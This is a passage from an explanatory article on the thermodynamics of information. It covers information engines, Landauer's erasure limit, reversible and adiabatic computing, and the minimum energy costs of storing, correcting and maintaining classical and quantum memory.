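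Suppose instead that the measurement is wrong one time in ten. Then I is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, so the engine can yield at most 0.37 kT per cycle. To reach that limit, the operator should stop the partition when the side indicated by the measurement fills nine-tenths of the box. Nine times out of ten, the molecule expands from half the box to nine-tenths of it and does 0.59 kT of work. One time in ten, it is on the other side, and squeezing it into the last tenth takes 1.61 kT. The average gain is 0.37 kT. Pushing the partition further would lose more work when the measurement is wrong than it would gain when the measurement is right.

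Sagawa and Ueda's later paper shows that measuring and erasing together require at least kT × I of work. This cancels the extra term, so the system and the demon together obey the ordinary second law. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) notes that their derivations rely on several assumptions about the feedback and the erasure, one of them physically unrealistic, and gives inequalities that hold without these assumptions.

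### Demons in the laboratory

*Information heat engine* (Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, 2010) describes the first engine of Szilard's type to be built. The team joined two plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, and pinned the pair to a glass surface under water so that it could only rotate. Electric fields made its energy vary with its angle like a spiral staircase, with barriers of about 3 kT and a rise of 1.1 kT per full turn. Left alone, the pair jumped at random in both directions and drifted downwards on average.

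Every 44 milliseconds a camera and computer measured the angle. If the pair had moved into a chosen region, the computer switched the fields, which in effect put a barrier behind it. The pair then climbed the staircase. It was in the chosen region 5.9% of the time, so each measurement yielded 0.22 nats of information. On average the pair gained 0.062 kT per cycle beyond the work the fields did on it, which is 28% of the maximum. When the computer waited too long before switching, the measurement was out of date and the pair drifted down again.

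Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came closer to the limit. Their box was a pair of tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, and an extra electron could sit on either one. A detector found which island held the electron, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. As the team slowly returned the voltage to its starting value, the electron began to hop between the islands again and took up heat from the metal. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine yielded an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, or about 0.9 kT ln 2 when only cycles without a detection or feedback error are counted. If the team had guessed the electron's position instead of measuring it, each cycle would have consumed about 1.55 kT ln 2 of work.

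In both experiments the demon was ordinary laboratory equipment, and the results cover only the work the small system gained. *Performance limits of information engines* (du Buisson, Sivak and Bechhoefer, 2024) reports that the same Finnish laboratory later put a demon and its system on one circuit, which allowed researchers to observe the thermodynamics of the demon's own information processing.

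Du Buisson and colleagues review a more powerful engine, in which a laser beam holds a glass bead in water. Whenever random motion carries the bead upwards, a controller moves the beam up after it. The best version stored 1,066 kT per second, which is about the power of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells. When the controller used only the latest reading, the engine stopped working once the measurement noise was about 1.4 times the bead's random motion, but when it combined all past readings into a best estimate, the engine worked at any noise level.

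### An erasure below Landauer's limit

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) report slowly erasing a bit with an average of 0.54 kT of energy, 78% of the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT. Their memory was a vibrating cantilever with two wells, like the one Barros and colleagues used. A feedback loop created the wells by changing the cantilever's resting point each time it crossed the midpoint. Dago and Bellon delayed the change until the cantilever had overshot the midpoint by about 0.2 nanometres. Each delayed change took energy out of the vibration, which made the cantilever effectively colder than the air. When they made the change early, the cantilever heated up and an erasure took about 1.3 times the limit.

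The experiment is consistent with Landauer's limit once the feedback loop is included, because the loop has to store which resting point it last selected. The limit appears to fail if only the cantilever and the air are counted. Dago and Bellon illustrate this with a very long feedback delay. The cantilever would then never leave its original well as long as the loop maintained two wells, and the measured work of a slow erasure would be zero. But the loop would still have to erase its own record of which well that was, which would take kT ln 2 of energy not included in the measured work. They infer this amount by analogy with Szilard's engine and didn't measure it in the electronics.

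### What blank memory is worth

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a terabyte of blank memory stores about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ J of free energy at 300 K, enough to lift an apple by 23 nanometres. Chemical fuel is far more concentrated, since burning one molecule of hydrogen provides as much free energy as about 140 blank bits. Like a battery, blank memory has to be charged, and wiping the terabyte to use it again takes at least as much work as it supplied.

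The conversion rate between information and work is as exact as the second law, and it supports the claim that negentropy of any kind, including order in a memory, can be used to do work. But this doesn't make information a practical source of energy. Du Buisson and colleagues note that their apparatus uses orders of magnitude more power than the theoretical minimum for processing the information. Even an ideal controller at the same temperature as the bath could at best extract as much work as it used.

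The balance changes if something other than the bath's heat shakes the bead. When the researchers added electrical noise that moved the bead but didn't affect the controller, the engine's output rose by orders of magnitude. In their calculations, it could be many times the minimum energy needed for the information processing. The source of the noise supplied the extra energy. Du Buisson and colleagues compare the engine to a sailing boat or a self-winding watch, which also gets useful work from irregular motion supplied from outside.

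## Can a computer run without spending free energy?

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that erases nothing can in theory use as little free energy per step as its designer likes, provided it runs slowly enough. Such a computer has to be logically reversible, meaning that each state determines the one before it. Engineers have begun to build circuits of this kind, though the energy savings so far are modest.

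### Gates that keep their inputs

Computers carry out calculations with logic gates, small circuits that turn input bits into output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its two inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. Two random inputs have 2 bits of entropy between them, while the output has only 0.81 bits. A machine that keeps the output and discards the inputs must therefore pass at least 1.19 bits of entropy to its surroundings, which takes 1.19 kT ln 2 of energy.

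IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output state can come from only one input. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible. The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli designed a reversible gate that can also compute AND. It has three inputs, a, b and c, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. The gate therefore swaps 110 and 111 and leaves the other six input patterns unchanged. No two inputs produce the same output, so the gate discards no information.

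If c starts as 0, it ends as a AND b. If c starts as 1, it ends as the opposite, called NAND. Any logic circuit can be made from NAND gates, so Toffoli gates can do everything an ordinary computer does. Applying the gate a second time undoes it, because c flips back.

However, every AND needs a fresh bit with a known value, and the machine has to keep a and b as well as the answer. A long calculation would fill the memory with intermediate results. Landauer recognised in 1961 that a computer could save everything, but thought doing so would only postpone the erasure.

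### Compute, copy, run backwards

Charles Bennett found a three-stage method for clearing the memory without erasing it, which he published in 1973 in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*. The magazine Works in Progress compares the method to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every trace of the walk.

1. The computer runs the program forwards. Whenever a step would discard information, the computer saves that information in a blank part of its memory, which builds up a history of the run.
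2. It copies the answer into another blank part of the memory.
3. It runs the program backwards and uses the history to undo every step. The history is then blank again, and only the input and the copied answer remain.

For example, a circuit can use three Toffoli gates to work out whether three bits, a, b and d, are all 1. It also needs two blank bits, s and r, both set to 0. The first gate puts a AND b into s. The second puts s AND d into r, which now holds the answer. The third repeats the first, which returns s to 0. If all three inputs are 1, s goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, while r goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. The circuit can clear s reversibly because a and b still hold the information used to compute s.

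The method takes about twice as long as running the program once, and the history can become very large. A processor that takes a billion steps a second and saves one bit per step fills 125 megabytes every second, or about 11 terabytes a day.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The computer divides the run into stages and, at the end of each one, saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything the program needs to continue. It then runs that stage backwards to clear its history. Checkpoints would also accumulate, but the computer can clear one by recalculating it from an earlier checkpoint. To get through two stages, it calculates checkpoint 1 from the start, calculates checkpoint 2 from checkpoint 1, and then recalculates checkpoint 1 from the start to clear it. Advancing two stages therefore takes three stages' worth of work.

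If the computer repeats the trick with pairs of stages, it does 9 stages' worth of work to advance four stages, and 27 to advance eight. A program of 1,024 stages takes 59,049 stages' worth of work, which is 58 times as long as with a full history. But the computer holds at most 11 checkpoints besides the starting state, and it needs room for the history of only one stage at a time. If it groups the stages in fours instead of twos, the program takes 16 times as long as with a full history and needs up to 16 checkpoints. Bennett proved that a program that takes time T and memory S can run reversibly in memory proportional to S log T and time that grows only slightly faster than T.

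Every extra step takes a little energy in a real machine. If the program takes 58 times as many steps, the computer may lose more energy by clearing its memory reversibly than by erasing it. A designer may then do better to erase part of the history.

### Charging a capacitor slowly

Logical reversibility removes the need to erase, but most chips, like the DRAM cell described earlier, also waste energy when they charge and discharge capacitors. An ordinary circuit charges a capacitor by suddenly connecting it to a supply at voltage V. If the capacitance is C, a charge of CV flows, and the supply delivers CV² of energy. The capacitor stores half of that, and the circuit's resistance turns the other half into heat. When the circuit later connects the capacitor to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

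An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually instead, so that the capacitor's voltage is never far behind. (Physicists use "adiabatic" for a process without any exchange of heat, but in circuit design it means changing voltages gently.) If charging takes a time t, the current is about CV/t. A current I in a resistance R produces I²R of heat per second, so the total heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

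The product RC is roughly the time the capacitor would take to charge if the full voltage were applied at once. If the circuit raises the voltage over 100 times that long, it loses a hundredth of CV², or a fiftieth of what sudden charging loses. Lowering the supply voltage just as gradually returns most of the stored energy to the supply.

This works only if the supply starts at the same voltage as the capacitor. Connecting a supply at zero to a charged capacitor makes the charge rush out, and the stored energy becomes heat. To avoid this when clearing a bit, the circuit needs another record of whether the bit is 0 or 1. A reversible circuit has such a record, so adiabatic circuits need reversible logic to recover most of their energy.

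With an illustrative capacitance of 10⁻¹⁶ farads, a supply of 0.7 volts and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, sudden charging loses 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, about 8,500 times the Landauer limit at 300 K. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* gives a similar estimate for silicon, a few thousand times the limit per logical operation. By the formula, charging over 17 nanoseconds would reduce the loss to the Landauer limit, and slower charging would reduce it further.

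But transistors also leak current when they are switched off, and a slower operation gives them more time to leak. If the leak is a billionth of an ampere, the total loss in this example is smallest when charging takes about 0.26 nanoseconds. It is then about 130 times the Landauer limit, and slower charging increases it. This is still less than a sixtieth of the loss from sudden charging.

### A ring that moves bits for less than the limit

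Superconducting circuits can lose much less energy than transistors. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes two circular shift registers, which pass bits from one position to the next. The better one was a loop 13 millimetres long, cooled to 4.2 K, with 256 Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between superconductors. Each bit was a magnetic vortex, and a small current pushed the vortices around the loop.

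Moving a bit past one junction took less than kT ln 2 of energy, provided each lap lasted longer than about 0.7 nanoseconds (fewer than 1.4 billion laps a second). This doesn't contradict Landauer's principle, because no information was lost as the vortices moved around the loop. The figure is for one junction, and a full lap at the top speed took 256 times as much. With the refrigeration overhead given earlier, the energy per junction at the threshold is about 14 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

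The ring did no logic, although such a ring could provide the clock signal for reversible circuits. The second register was a step closer to logic because part of it consisted of nSQUIDs, pairs of junctions whose energy curve can change smoothly from one well to two, which makes them suitable for reversible gates. It lost about 16 times kT ln 2 per shift. Tolpygo and colleagues suspect that some of this loss came from the vortices speeding up in the ordinary sections and slowing down in the nSQUID sections, and some from trapped magnetic flux.

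### Ice River

Engineers have also built reversible logic in ordinary silicon. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Michael Frank had an early interest in artificial intelligence and has worked on reversible logic since the 1990s, after realising how much energy AI would use. He now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that has built a test chip called Ice River.

Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the Ice River chip drew about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Its voltages rise and fall gradually, and energy moves back and forth between the logic and a power supply on the same chip, much as it does in a pendulum. Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with such a power supply, and that earlier chips had only one or the other.

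Vaire made the measurements itself. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* quotes factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. Both come from Hannah Earley, the company's chief technology officer. The factors make more sense as a conventional circuit's energy use divided by the chip's, although the article describes them as the energy the chip recovers divided by the energy a conventional circuit would lose. On the first reading, the capacitors saved about 44 per cent and the adder about 29 per cent, which fits the figure in Science News.

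The adder is a better guide than the capacitor array to how much energy a computer could save, because the array doesn't calculate anything. But Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the resonator that recycles the energy. A second chip is meant to compete with ordinary designs on power, performance and area. DevX reported that Vaire was sending test kits to potential customers and academic laboratories.

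Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips in April 2026 as proof of concept rather than commercial products. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Outside engineers are more cautious. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic circuits are slow. Designers can compensate by packing more of these circuits together, since they give off less heat, but the extra hardware costs money.

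### How speed depends on size

Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must dissipate some free energy, and that the minimum loss per operation is proportional to the computer's speed. This limits how fast a reversible computer can run, although a talk from Sandia National Laboratories called the potential of reversible computing "almost unlimited".

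One of Earley's examples is a computer made of molecules. Each state of the calculation is a different molecule, and two kinds of fuel molecule drive it. A "forward" fuel molecule moves the calculation on by one step and turns into a "backward" one. A backward molecule can undo a step and turn into a forward one. With equal numbers of both, the calculation moves back and forth and makes no net progress on average. If 51 per cent of the fuel is forward, it gradually advances, and each net step dissipates kT ln(51/49), or 0.04 kT. That is 6 per cent of the Landauer limit, but the computer runs at only 2 per cent of the speed it would have if all the fuel were forward. Halving the surplus of forward fuel roughly halves both the speed and the energy dissipated per net step.

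The same relationship makes many slow computers more efficient than one fast one. Two machines at half speed together do as many operations as one at full speed, but lose half as much energy per operation. This matters most for very large computers, which have trouble getting rid of heat. Heat must leave and free energy must enter through the surface, so the surface area A limits both. An irreversible computer loses a fixed minimum of energy per operation, so its total rate of operations can grow only in proportion to A.

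A reversible computer can also make use of its volume V. Suppose it has N parts, with N proportional to V, and the whole computer does ν operations a second. Each part does ν/N, and its loss per second is proportional to (ν/N)², because both the number of operations and the loss on each are proportional to speed. All N parts together lose energy in proportion to ν²/N, and that cannot exceed what the surface can carry. So ν²/V can grow only as fast as A, which gives

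rate ∝ √(AV).

Earley set out this result in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). For a sphere of radius r, the rate of computation grows as r² if the computer is irreversible and as r^2.5 if it is reversible. Making the sphere 100 times wider thus allows an irreversible computer 10,000 times as many operations a second, and a reversible one 100,000 times as many. Each part of the larger reversible computer runs at a tenth of its former speed, and each unit of free energy supports ten times as many operations. The advantage depends on shape. In a thin sheet that grows only sideways, volume increases in proportion to area, so the reversible computer's rate also grows only in proportion to area.

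This weakens the comparison between free energy and money, because the number of operations a computer can do with a joule isn't fixed. An agent with plenty of matter and time can do the same calculation with less free energy than an agent in a hurry.

### Do thermal fluctuations rule it out?

John Norton, who disputed the usual derivation of Landauer's principle, also argued in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013) that nearly lossless steps are impossible for single molecules. In a thermodynamically reversible process, the forces are almost balanced at every moment. That works for a steam engine, but random thermal motion can push a single molecule backwards as easily as forwards. A perfectly balanced step may therefore never finish, or may reverse after finishing.

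Making a step likely to finish requires an increase in entropy. Since entropy is k ln Ω, a state with more entropy is more probable. If finishing a step raises total entropy by ΔS, the odds that the system is at the end of the step rather than the beginning are

e^(ΔS/k) to 1.

A 95 per cent chance of being at the end means odds of 19 to 1, which requires a ΔS of k ln 19, or about 3k. At temperature T this means dissipating about 3 kT of free energy, more than four times the Landauer limit. If every step of a computation had to dissipate this much, making the computation logically reversible would save very little free energy.

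However, the formula gives the free energy needed to finish reliably, and a computation doesn't have to finish each step reliably before it begins the next. Suppose the molecular computer has a million steps to complete and equal amounts of forward and backward fuel, and only its last step releases free energy, 17 kT of it. The release makes the finished state about 24 million times as likely as any one of the million unfinished states, so the odds are about 24 to 1 that the computer has finished. The total loss is 17 kT, or 0.000017 kT per step. The computation is extremely slow, since a random walk needs about a trillion hops to cover a million steps, but a small surplus of forward fuel would speed it up.

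Norton compared computers of this kind to a gas expanding into a vacuum, which is an irreversible process. The comparison is correct, and most of the 17 kT goes into that expansion, from one starting state to a million possible states. But the entropy of the expansion increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would need about 24 kT in total for the same odds.

Most computers do need their steps to finish on time, because a clock signal drives them. Norton rightly insisted that the energy used by the clock has to count too, though many laboratory experiments on single bits leave it out. But one clock can drive millions of gates, so the energy needed to make it tick reliably can be shared among them. The physicist Benjamin Machta showed in 2015 that a system that drives itself through a series of changes must dissipate some free energy, however slowly it goes.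 He also found that this minimum grows more slowly than the size of the system it controls, so the share per gate falls as the number of gates increases.

The superconducting ring is consistent with this. At the threshold, a vortex used 0.69 kT per junction, less than a quarter of Norton's 3 kT. Over a full lap it used about 180 kT, far more than it needed to move forward reliably. Norton's argument rules out the perfectly lossless steps that textbook proofs assume for a single molecule, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum for each step of a long or large computation.

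### What a reversible computer still uses up

Bennett's method needs blank memory at the start, and preparing it takes free energy. After the run, the part that held the history is blank again and can be reused, but the part that holds the answer is not. A computer that still has the input can clear an old answer by running the program again, but one that keeps every answer it produces will eventually run out of blank memory.

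New information from outside is harder to clear. If a camera records the pattern of leaves on a tree, the computer can't recalculate the picture from other data, so it has to store or erase it. The minimum energy needed to erase the picture is tiny, though, and the computer is likely to lose much more by running at a useful speed.

Correcting errors also takes free energy. Edward Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, whose collisions would act as logic gates. In principle it would lose no energy, and its operator could recover the energy of the moving balls at the end. But each collision magnifies small errors in the balls' paths. Earley cites a calculation by Bennett that even the weak, changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within about a hundred collisions. A working version would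 have to keep correcting the balls' paths, and each correction would move the error's entropy somewhere else. A computer whose program never erases anything would therefore still need free energy to correct errors.

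## What does it cost to keep something as it is?

Keeping something unchanged doesn't always use up negentropy, at least over limited times. It takes no free energy if an energy barrier protects the thing, as one protects letters carved in stone. The protection lasts until random motion carries the thing over the barrier. Where no barrier is high enough, an agent has to keep finding changes and reversing them, and each correction moves entropy into the surroundings.

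### How long a barrier lasts

Imagine a bead in one of two wells with a barrier of height E between them. Heat makes the bead rattle about, and each rattle has a chance of roughly e^(−E/kT) of carrying it across. If it makes one attempt every τ₀ seconds, it stays put on average for

lifetime ≈ τ₀ e^(E/kT).

If thermal fluctuations give a bit one chance to flip every nanosecond, a barrier of 40 kT holds it for about 7 years on average, and one of 60 kT for about 3.6 billion years. Holding the bit does not use up the barrier. A large store needs only slightly higher barriers than a small one to keep errors as rare. In a store of 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes), about 280,000 bits flip each year with 60 kT barriers, but the average is less than one with 73 kT barriers.

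The lifetime is just as sensitive to temperature. A barrier of 40 kT at 300 K is 60 kT at 200 K, so cooling the memory by 100 degrees extends its lifetime from 7 years to 3.6 billion years. Keeping it that cold in a warm room requires running a refrigerator the whole time, but no refrigeration is needed if the surroundings are already at 200 K.

Heating has the opposite effect, which lets engineers test very durable materials. A barrier that lasts 3.6 billion years at 300 K would fail in about three hours at 600 K. In *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) heated tungsten sealed in silicon nitride and concluded that it would last as long as they wanted, between a million and a billion years. Such tests assume that the same process destroys the material at high and low temperatures.

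Microsoft has developed a passive store that holds 4.8 terabytes in a plate of glass 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, as described in *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*. According to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), heat tests suggest the data would last more than 10,000 years, whereas magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades. The project's director, Richard Black (2026), notes in *Project Silica* that nobody has to copy the data or check it for errors, so the energy used depends on how often people write and read it.

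A computer's working memory uses energy just to hold data. In dynamic RAM (DRAM), the charge in each cell leaks away, so the computer has to read and rewrite it many times a second. Static RAM, a faster type, holds each bit with transistors that draw power continuously. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, found that erasing a bit in dynamic RAM wastes the least energy when it is done very slowly. In static RAM, the most efficient erasure takes a limited time, because a slow one wastes energy on holding the bit.

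Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017), in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, asked how little energy a refresh could take. In their model, each refresh narrows the range of the memory's position inside one well, and the range widens again until the next refresh. Narrowing it from σ₁ to σ₀ removes k ln(σ₁/σ₀) of entropy, so it takes at least kT ln(σ₁/σ₀) of work. Frequent refreshes leave little widening to undo, and the total work over a fixed period can in theory be made arbitrarily small. In that limit, though, the memory would be refreshing constantly and nobody could use it. When the team performed single refreshes on a vibrating cantilever, the heat approached the minimum at slow speeds. They calculated that refreshes of realistic length take orders of magnitude more energy.

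This kind of refresh doesn't repair a bit that has already flipped. Quantum mechanics also prevents the range from shrinking to zero, which leaves some chance of a flip before the next refresh. Chiuchiù and colleagues estimate that one micromechanical memory can store a bit for at most about two years if the risk of loss must stay below one in a million. Storing a bit for longer requires spare copies.

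### What correcting an error costs

The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A machine checks whether the first two copies agree and whether the last two agree. If only the first check fails, the first copy has flipped. If only the second fails, the third copy has flipped, and if both fail, the middle copy has. The machine then flips the wrong copy back. The results of the two checks, called the syndrome, locate the error without revealing whether the stored bit is 0 or 1.

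Like Maxwell's demon, the machine now has a record to erase, the syndrome. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare error correction to refrigeration because it moves entropy out of the data and into spare memory. In *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, Levitin and Toffoli find that if noise has added entropy S to a computer, correcting the errors must release at least TS of heat into surroundings at temperature T.

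To work this out for a store, suppose that each bit flips with probability p between one correction and the next. Just before a correction, the entropy per bit is

H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits,

and the correction takes at least H × kT ln 2 of work per bit. If one bit in a million flips each year and the machine corrects the store once a year, H is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits. A store of 10¹⁵ bits, counting the spare copies, then gains about 2 × 10¹⁰ bits of entropy a year. Removing it takes at least 6 × 10⁻¹¹ J at 300 K.

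A billion bits flip in that year, so each error accounts for about 21 bits of entropy. Most of this is information about where the error is, since picking out one bit in a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers. More frequent checks raise the minimum, because errors are then rarer in each round and locating each one takes more information. With a check every second, each error accounts for 46 bits. But waiting too long between checks risks two errors in the same group of three, which the code can't correct.

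Real storage uses far more energy than the minimum. A few large hard drives can hold 10¹⁵ bits. If they draw 25 watts in total, they use about 8 × 10⁸ J a year, or 10¹⁹ times the minimum, mostly to keep the disks spinning so that people can reach the data quickly. The laser that writes Microsoft's glass uses 10.1 nanojoules per bit, or about 10⁷ J for 10¹⁵ bits. Spread over 10,000 years, this is about 1,000 J a year, still more than 10¹³ times the minimum for correcting the errors above.

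Brains don't come close either. According to *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (2023), a fruit fly uses about 10 millijoules per bit to form a long-term memory, a million times what the laser uses. The estimate comes from experiments in which flies that had learned to associate a smell with an electric shock died sooner than other flies when both were starved.

### Upkeep in a living cell

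Many proteins in cells are concentrated enough that they would misfold and clump together if left alone. Helper proteins called chaperones use energy from the fuel molecule ATP to limit this. In *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017) calculated the least power that this kind of maintenance requires.

Their simplest example has two states, working and failed. Let p₁ and p₀ be the fractions of proteins in each, and let the working state have ΔE more energy. Some proteins fail on their own and a few recover on their own, for a net loss of J working proteins per second. Each net failure loses free energy equal to ΔE + kT ln(p₁/p₀). The second term arises because the working state is far more crowded than the failed one, so that moving a protein into it is like pushing gas into a fuller container. To hold the fractions steady, the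 chaperones must replace what is lost:

power ≥ J × (ΔE + kT ln(p₁/p₀)).

Suppose that a working protein fails about once an hour and ΔE is 5 kT. Without a supply of free energy, fewer than 1 per cent of the proteins would be working. Keeping 99 per cent working takes at least 9.5 kT an hour for each protein, or about one ATP molecule every two hours, since each molecule supplies about 20 kT. Keeping 99.99 per cent working takes at least 14.2 kT an hour, so reducing the failed fraction a hundredfold raises the minimum by only about half.

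The work needed to correct errors in a memory follows the same pattern. When the two states have equal energy and one bit in a million is wrong, undoing each flip takes kT ln(10⁶) of work, the same 20 bits as before.

For a system with any number of states at one temperature, the driving power must at least equal the rate at which free energy would start to fall if the driving stopped. Horowitz and colleagues showed that the power used by driven repairs approaches this minimum only when the repairs run much faster than the spontaneous changes. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extended the result to other kinds of control.

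The bound assumes that the energies of the states are fixed. An agent that could alter them so that the desired state became the equilibrium would use energy to make that change, but none to maintain the state afterward. A barrier instead saves energy by making failures so rare that J is almost zero.

In a second example from the 2017 paper, a protein diffuses quickly through a cell. Keeping it inside an open region a micrometre across by constant driving takes at least 3,000 kT a second, or the energy from roughly 100 ATP molecules. That is between 1 and 100 times the heat a fast-growing microbe gives off per protein. A membrane could confine the protein without this continual use of energy. Proteins that attract one another can also gather without driving, although the attraction slows their movement.

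### Why noise stops a reversible computer

A computer built only from reversible gates never erases bits, so it can't get rid of the entropy that noise adds. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (1996), in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, worked out how quickly that entropy ruins a calculation. In their model, all the input and blank memory are present at the start, and every bit has a probability p of flipping at each step.

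They tracked the number of bits in the computer minus their entropy in bits, which is the memory's negentropy. Reversible gates leave it unchanged. Each round of noise multiplies it by at most (1 − 2p)², so a computer with n bits has no more than

n (1 − 2p)^(2m)

left after m steps. With a trillion bits and a flip rate of one in a thousand, less than one bit is left after 6,900 steps, and the whole memory is close to random. Doubling the memory adds only about 170 steps. A much lower flip rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would delay the same result to 7 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 80 days at a billion steps a second.

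Spare copies protect a calculation from errors only briefly. Aharonov and colleagues describe a circuit that starts with many copies of each bit, takes a majority vote among groups of three at every step, and continues with the results. The errors stay behind in the copies it no longer uses. Only a third of the copies remain after each vote, so a calculation of 20 steps needs 3.5 billion copies of every input bit, and one of 40 steps needs about 10¹⁹.

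The restriction disappears if the computer can take in blank bits during the run, because it can then move the entropy of the errors into them. Making more blank bits requires free energy.

*Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) proves a similar result for grids of cells that all follow one reversible rule. A region n cells wide becomes indistinguishable from noise after a number of steps proportional to log n. The method with many copies doesn't work there, because each cell interacts only with nearby cells. It is still unknown how much irreversibility such a computer needs.

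Both proofs assume that noise reaches every bit at every step. Taati points out that a machine working on a few bits at a time exposes only those bits to much noise, so it might last longer. The rest of its data could sit behind high barriers, so its running time would depend partly on how good its passive memory is.

### Can quantum information keep itself?

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Noise easily disturbs these combinations, and measuring a qubit directly destroys its combination. Quantum codes therefore measure only a syndrome, much as the three-copy code does. Aharonov and colleagues extended their proof to quantum circuits, showing that these codes need fresh blank qubits for as long as they run.

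*Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (Czartowski and Binder, 2026) finds that the minimum work depends on how the machine records the syndrome. In the three-copy code, for example, if each copy flips 1 per cent of the time, the full syndrome has 0.24 bits of entropy. Each of the two answers has 0.14 bits, so erasing them separately takes 0.28 bits' worth of work. This is more than 0.24 because separate erasure doesn't use the fact that a flip of the middle copy changes both answers. A machine that treats each answer as a random bit uses 2 bits' worth.

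Some quantum codes have a lower minimum energy requirement because different errors need the same correction, so the machine doesn't have to record which one happened. Checks that involve fewer qubits also lower the minimum when noise is low. Czartowski and Binder leave out the energy used by the gates, the readout and the ordinary computer that interprets the syndrome. *Thermodynamics of Ahn–Doherty–Landahl Continuous Quantum Error Correction* (2026) reports simulations of a three-qubit code under constant monitoring. The first improvements in protection took little power, but getting close to perfect protection took more and more power.

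A self-correcting quantum memory would need none of this work. An ordinary magnet already stores a classical bit without it. Heat constantly flips single atoms in the magnet, but a flipped patch has an edge where neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, and a longer edge takes more energy. Large patches are therefore rare, and small ones usually shrink. Such a memory needs no power because it is in equilibrium with its surroundings, which supply the heat that causes small errors and absorb it again when the errors disappear.

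Standard quantum codes on a flat surface lack this protection. Their errors form strings, and only the two ends of a string take energy, so heat can stretch it across the whole memory without supplying more. Making the memory larger therefore doesn't make it last longer. Physicists knew of a code that works in four dimensions of space, but for years nobody could find one that works in three.

Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lin (2026), in *A passive self-correcting quantum memory in three dimensions*, found a three-dimensional quantum memory that protects a stored qubit without active error correction. They start with a small code and enlarge it in rounds, alternating between doubling the energy of one basic type of quantum error and doubling that of the other. The qubit can then be lost only if a large number m of failed checks form a connected cluster. The number of possible clusters grows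 no faster than B^m, for some constant B, while heat produces any particular one with a probability of about e^(−mε/kT), where ε is the energy of a failed check. Below a critical temperature, this probability falls faster than the number of clusters grows, and they proved that the memory's lifetime increases exponentially with a power of the number of qubits.

*Self-Correcting 3D Surface Code with Growing Local Dimension* (2026) presents another three-dimensional memory, whose lifetime grows exponentially with the cube root of its size. Its basic units need more levels as the memory grows. Neither memory has been built yet, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open how to prepare theirs efficiently and whether a computer could also work passively. But their proof shows that, in principle, quantum information doesn't need constant upkeep if its surroundings are cold enough.

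### Very long times

Cooling can't extend the life of a passive store forever. In quantum mechanics, an object can tunnel through a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to cross. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the probability as roughly

exp(−2r √(2mE) / ħ),

where r is the width of the barrier, E its height, m the mass of the moving part and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Temperature doesn't appear in the formula. Heavier and larger bits are safer, and a bit made of many atoms would almost never tunnel as a whole, but its atoms can still rearrange themselves one by one.

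Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Freeman Dyson that solid matter behaves like a liquid over about 10⁶⁵ years. Over such times a rock would flow into a sphere under its own gravity. The tunnelling formula gives a similar figure. For an iron atom facing a barrier 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J high and 0.05 nanometres wide, the exponent is about −200. At one attempt every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, the atom moves roughly once every 10⁶⁵ years.

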